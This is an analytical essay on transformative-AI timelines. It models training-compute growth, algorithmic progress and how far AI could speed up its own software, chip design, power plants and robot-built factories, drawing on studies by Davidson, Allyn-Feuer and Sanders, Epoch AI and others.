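Suppose the computation needed to train transformative AI is equally likely to lie in any of the eight orders of magnitude between 10²⁷ and 10³⁵ FLOP. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they cover 0.6 orders of magnitude annually, which gives a 7.5% chance of success each year. If they grow 1.5-fold a year, the chance is only about 2%. Four years of the faster growth up to 2030 would give a 30% chance in total, and twelve years of the slower growth from 2031 to 2042 would give 26%. So even if the chance per year peaks in the 2020s, the years after the peak can matter almost as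 much because there are more of them.

This example leaves out improvements in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that these have the same effect as multiplying computation by about 3.5 each year, which is nearly as much as the fourfold annual growth in training computation. If algorithms kept improving at that rate while growth in training computation fell to 1.5-fold, total progress would slow by less than 40%. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth in computation, as in their model, total progress would slow by about 70%.

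There are good reasons to expect some link between algorithmic progress and growth in computing. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and Erdil notes that many important improvements seem to work only in large models, so nobody could have found or used them with much less computing. Epoch AI also thinks that progress depends partly on this growth, but calls this a key uncertainty.

Algorithmic progress may depend less on growth in computing if AI takes over more of the research. In one version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends on researchers' labour as well as experiments. If AI greatly increased that labour, algorithms could keep improving quickly while computing grew slowly. Their main model excludes an extreme form of this, often called a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Erdil gives about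 a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without the stock of chips more than doubling. He admits that his arguments against such a speed-up are not very strong, because nobody knows how far extra research effort can make up for a shortage of experiments.

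## Whether AI could speed up the building of its own hardware

Slower growth in spending would matter less if AI could do the engineering. An AI too expensive for call-centre work could still design chips or plan factories, and so help produce the hardware that makes later AI cheap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this would help much before 2043. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) estimated that AI's help could shorten the last stretch of progress from about twelve years to five.

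### The case that help would come too late

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic, partly because of timing. They think even an expensive AGI needs many of the same advances as a cheap one, so it will probably appear late in the period. That would leave little time to build factories and power plants, which take years to complete and depend on scarce natural resources. They also expect the first AGIs to resemble very capable people. Thousands of clever engineers have worked on these logistical problems for decades, and more minds like theirs would not solve them all at once.

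Larger orders of accelerators take longer to fill. By one set of estimates, a cloud company can allocate ten accelerators in seconds and install a thousand within weeks or months, but ten million would need new factories, and a billion would also need many more suppliers of equipment and materials. Much of this work can go on at the same time, but even with better planning, someone has to build the tools that make a factory's tools before anyone can equip the factory.

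Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not rule out help from AI. They say the small chance they gave to making 1 billion wafers partly reflects the possibility of AI-driven manufacturing.

Their point about timing is the easiest to dispute, because AI engineers need not be cheap or numerous. Ten thousand of them, each using 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would need 1 million H100s, about 2% of the computing power likely to have been sold by the end of 2026. Running those chips around the clock would cost about 22 billion dollars a year at 2023 prices. The chip industry could afford that long before AI became cheap enough for ordinary jobs.

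### Davidson's model

Davidson's model follows the effective computation of the largest training run:

Effective computation = efficiency of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

As effective computation grows, AI can do more tasks, which speeds up research on algorithms and chips and makes the economy grow, increasing all three factors. Davidson uses the model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to all of it.

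He guesses that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective computation to do all cognitive work as to do a fifth of it. In his simulation, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI's help. When he varied the assumptions across 10,000 simulations, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the results under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

These figures measure how long the change takes but not when it begins, so a fast change could still finish after the contest deadline. The median date by which AI could take over all cognitive work was early 2043, a few months after that deadline. The median moved to 2033 when Davidson assumed that training would need about 100,000 times less computation.

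The amount of help AI can give depends on the tasks it cannot yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that a fixed number of researchers could achieve with unlimited computing:

Maximum research output = output without AI ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At zero, every task has to grow in step. Davidson's best guess corresponds to a σ of two thirds. The table shows the maximum increase in research output:

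| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 1 million-fold |

Automating 90% of research could multiply output by ten or by a thousand, depending on a parameter for which Davidson had only weak evidence. A shortage of equipment would also limit the gains. His "wild guess" is that, without extra equipment, unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would increase world output about sixfold and progress in hardware research about 100-fold.

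### Three loops and their delays

AI could add to its own computing power through three feedback loops, which run at very different speeds.

| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before the first benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and programs on existing chips | Days to months |
| Chip design | Accelerators made in existing factories | About 2 years |
| Construction | Factories, their tools and power plants | 1 to 5 years for most plants, longer if toolmakers must expand first |

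The two years for chip design are roughly the time between recent Nvidia generations. Davidson's model includes a delay between hardware research and new chips, but not delays in putting AI to use. He expects those delays to be short in AI research and chip production, because neither needs public acceptance and both face less regulation than consumer products.

### Better software on the same chips

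The software loop needs no new hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong it would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In proportional terms:

Strength of the loop = algorithmic progress per increase in research effort × research effort per increase in AI capability × AI capability per increase in algorithmic efficiency

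Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research effort at 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, where tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of at least 15% per point.

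Nobody has measured well how much AI increases productivity. In one survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it was still unclear how much such tools helped, so productivity rose by an average of about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency less than doubles research effort, and the acceleration fades.

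Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the return has been rising, so the average may understate the latest return. In a hypothetical case where productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest increase would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself could therefore become outdated quickly.

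Even a strong loop can stall if AI improves only part of the software. If two processes each use half the computing and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that supports Erdil's point about improvements that work only in large models. AI researchers could invent such improvements faster than anyone could build the chips to use them.

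The computing needed for experiments may be a tighter limit. A million AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing chips if careful thought can replace most experiments, but if each idea needs its own large test, most of their ideas would have to wait for computing time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how far research labour can replace computing and found in its baseline model that the two are strong substitutes. In a version where experiments grow along with the leading models, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, which means extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

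Data on research computing and wages are scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. AI companies' heavy use of computing for experiments fits the pessimistic estimate but does not confirm it, because better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer.

### Better chips from existing factories

Better chip designs could increase the supply of computing without new factories. Google already uses a machine-learning system called AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on its TPUs, though this is only one step in chip design.

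Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. Recent spending added about 5% a year to the cumulative total. If AI made research ten times as productive, one year of research would add the equivalent of 50% to that total, and computation per dollar would rise 7.6-fold (1.5⁵). If AI made research 100 times as productive, which is the limit Davidson sets without extra equipment, one year would multiply the total by six and computation per dollar by almost 7,800 (6⁵).

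This calculation leaves out the penalty in Davidson's model for having many researchers work at once. Even so, 7,800-fold is more than the roughly 5,000-fold cost reduction that would be possible if chips were free and reached the central estimate of silicon's efficiency limit. The historical relation must therefore stop holding at some point, however many AI researchers there are.

At recent rates of improvement, chips in 2032 will be 10 to 20 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Ho and colleagues consider 200 times the H100's efficiency the most likely limit, which would leave room for another 10- to 20-fold gain. AI could help designers reach this limit sooner, but exceeding it would probably take a replacement for the conventional silicon chip.

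After its invention, a replacement would have to go into mass production and find customers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine an inventor who solves every technical problem of DNA computing and unveils a chip in 2027. She would still need years to increase production and persuade a customer such as Apple to depend on the chip, while engineers learned to write software for it. A chip made only for AI could avoid some of these delays by fitting into existing data centres and running a narrow range of programs. The fastest comparable change that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention is a new kind of head for magnetic disk drives, which took about five years to go from breakthrough to mass production and was far simpler than a new transistor.

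### Factories built by robots

The construction loop could in principle grow the fastest in the long run. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call this possibility an industrial explosion. Robots would build factories that make more robots, while AI did the engineering and management. Ignoring compounding, the speed depends on a simple ratio:

Doubling time = value of equipment in use ÷ value of new equipment it makes in a year

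Suppose factories worth $100 billion make $25 billion worth of equipment a year. If all of it goes into expansion, the factories take four years to double, or 16 months if robots allow them to run three shifts a day instead of one.

Chip factories would gain much less from extra shifts because they already run day and night. Robots would have to help build more EUV machines to increase the factories' output by much.

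Robots themselves can multiply more easily than chip factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI study, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. To see what urgent demand might do, they looked at earlier surges:

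| Product | Yearly growth before the surge | Yearly growth during it |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

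Factory construction would delay robot production at first. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant in the United States might take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 construction workers and up to 120,000 staff.

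The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each. But manufacturers don't need clean rooms to expand production, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

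In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main scenario, robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They estimate that 800 billion hours of physical work a year would take about 40 million new robots annually, if each lasts 20,000 hours. Two or three doublings from 5 to 10 million would reach that level.

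The scenario assumes people still run the factories, and it leaves out most of the effect of robots building other robots. Denain and Rivière expect that effect to become important only after the first few waves of production, so their figures are more useful for the first years of an expansion than for the following decade.

Today's robots would also do less work than the same number of people. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and can rarely handle new tasks or surroundings without extra training. At those speeds, 10 million robots working 20 hours a day would do the work of about 2.5 to 8 million people on eight-hour shifts.

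Humanoid robots should get cheaper as production grows. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts their current cost at about 100,000 dollars each and assumes that it falls 20% with each doubling of production. Going from 10,000 to 10 million robots a year is about ten doublings, which would reduce the cost to roughly 11,000 dollars. Robots at that price could do much of the routine work of building data centres and solar plants, but they would do little to speed up making the mirrors for EUV machines.

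### If AI could do most engineering by 2032

The dates below assume that such AI arrives at the start of 2032 and that companies use it immediately.

| What AI adds | First effect | By the start of 2036 | By the start of 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 2032 | About 9 times less computation for the same task | The same gain or more |
| Better chip designs | 2034 | About twice the computation from each new wafer | Silicon near its limit, possibly even without AI |
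| New power plants | 2033 to 2036 | Some solar and gas plants | All common types, including nuclear |
| New EUV machines and chip factories | Late 2035 | Almost nothing | About three times as many machines |
| A replacement for the transistor | 2037 or later | Nothing | Possible only with unusually fast development |

The figure for algorithms assumes that their efficiency would otherwise triple each year, and that AI doubles the speed of progress for two years before the easy improvements run out. Algorithms would then become 81 times as efficient in those two years instead of nine times. If experiments are the main constraint on progress, the extra gain could be much smaller.

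The table's estimate for chip design is based on the computation per new wafer growing about twofold a year from 2034, instead of 1.4-fold. By 2036, existing factories would then produce twice as much computing capacity as they otherwise would. The advantage may shrink later, because chips improving at the ordinary rate would also approach the efficiency limit by the early 2040s.

EUV machines take longer because one supplier has to expand before the next. Suppose parts makers need two years to add capacity and ASML needs another year to build and install the extra machines, while builders put up the chip factories during the same period. After several months of testing and production, the first additional chips would ship in late 2035. If ASML's output then grew 50% a year from 110 machines a year, about 6,600 machines would exist by 2043, compared with about 2,000 if output stayed level.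 The 50% growth rate is an assumption. Several of the wartime expansions were faster, but EUV machines are much harder to make than the products involved.

How much this help is needed depends on how much computation an AI worker uses. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the industry could probably make enough chips for the reference workforce by 2036 without it. At 10¹⁷, a ninefold gain from software would cut the requirement to about 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁸, the same gain would still leave about 10¹⁷, so the workforce would also need better chips or many more factories.

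Forecasters disagree about whether AI could do this work as early as 2032. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. They also cite a 2025 survey on whether growth in effective computation would triple by 2029. The median estimate of the chance was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

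If AI able to do most engineering arrived in 2038 instead, the first chips from the additional EUV machines would ship in late 2041. That would leave only about a year before the deadline, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would be largely right about factories. Every existing chip could still be running better algorithms before the deadline.
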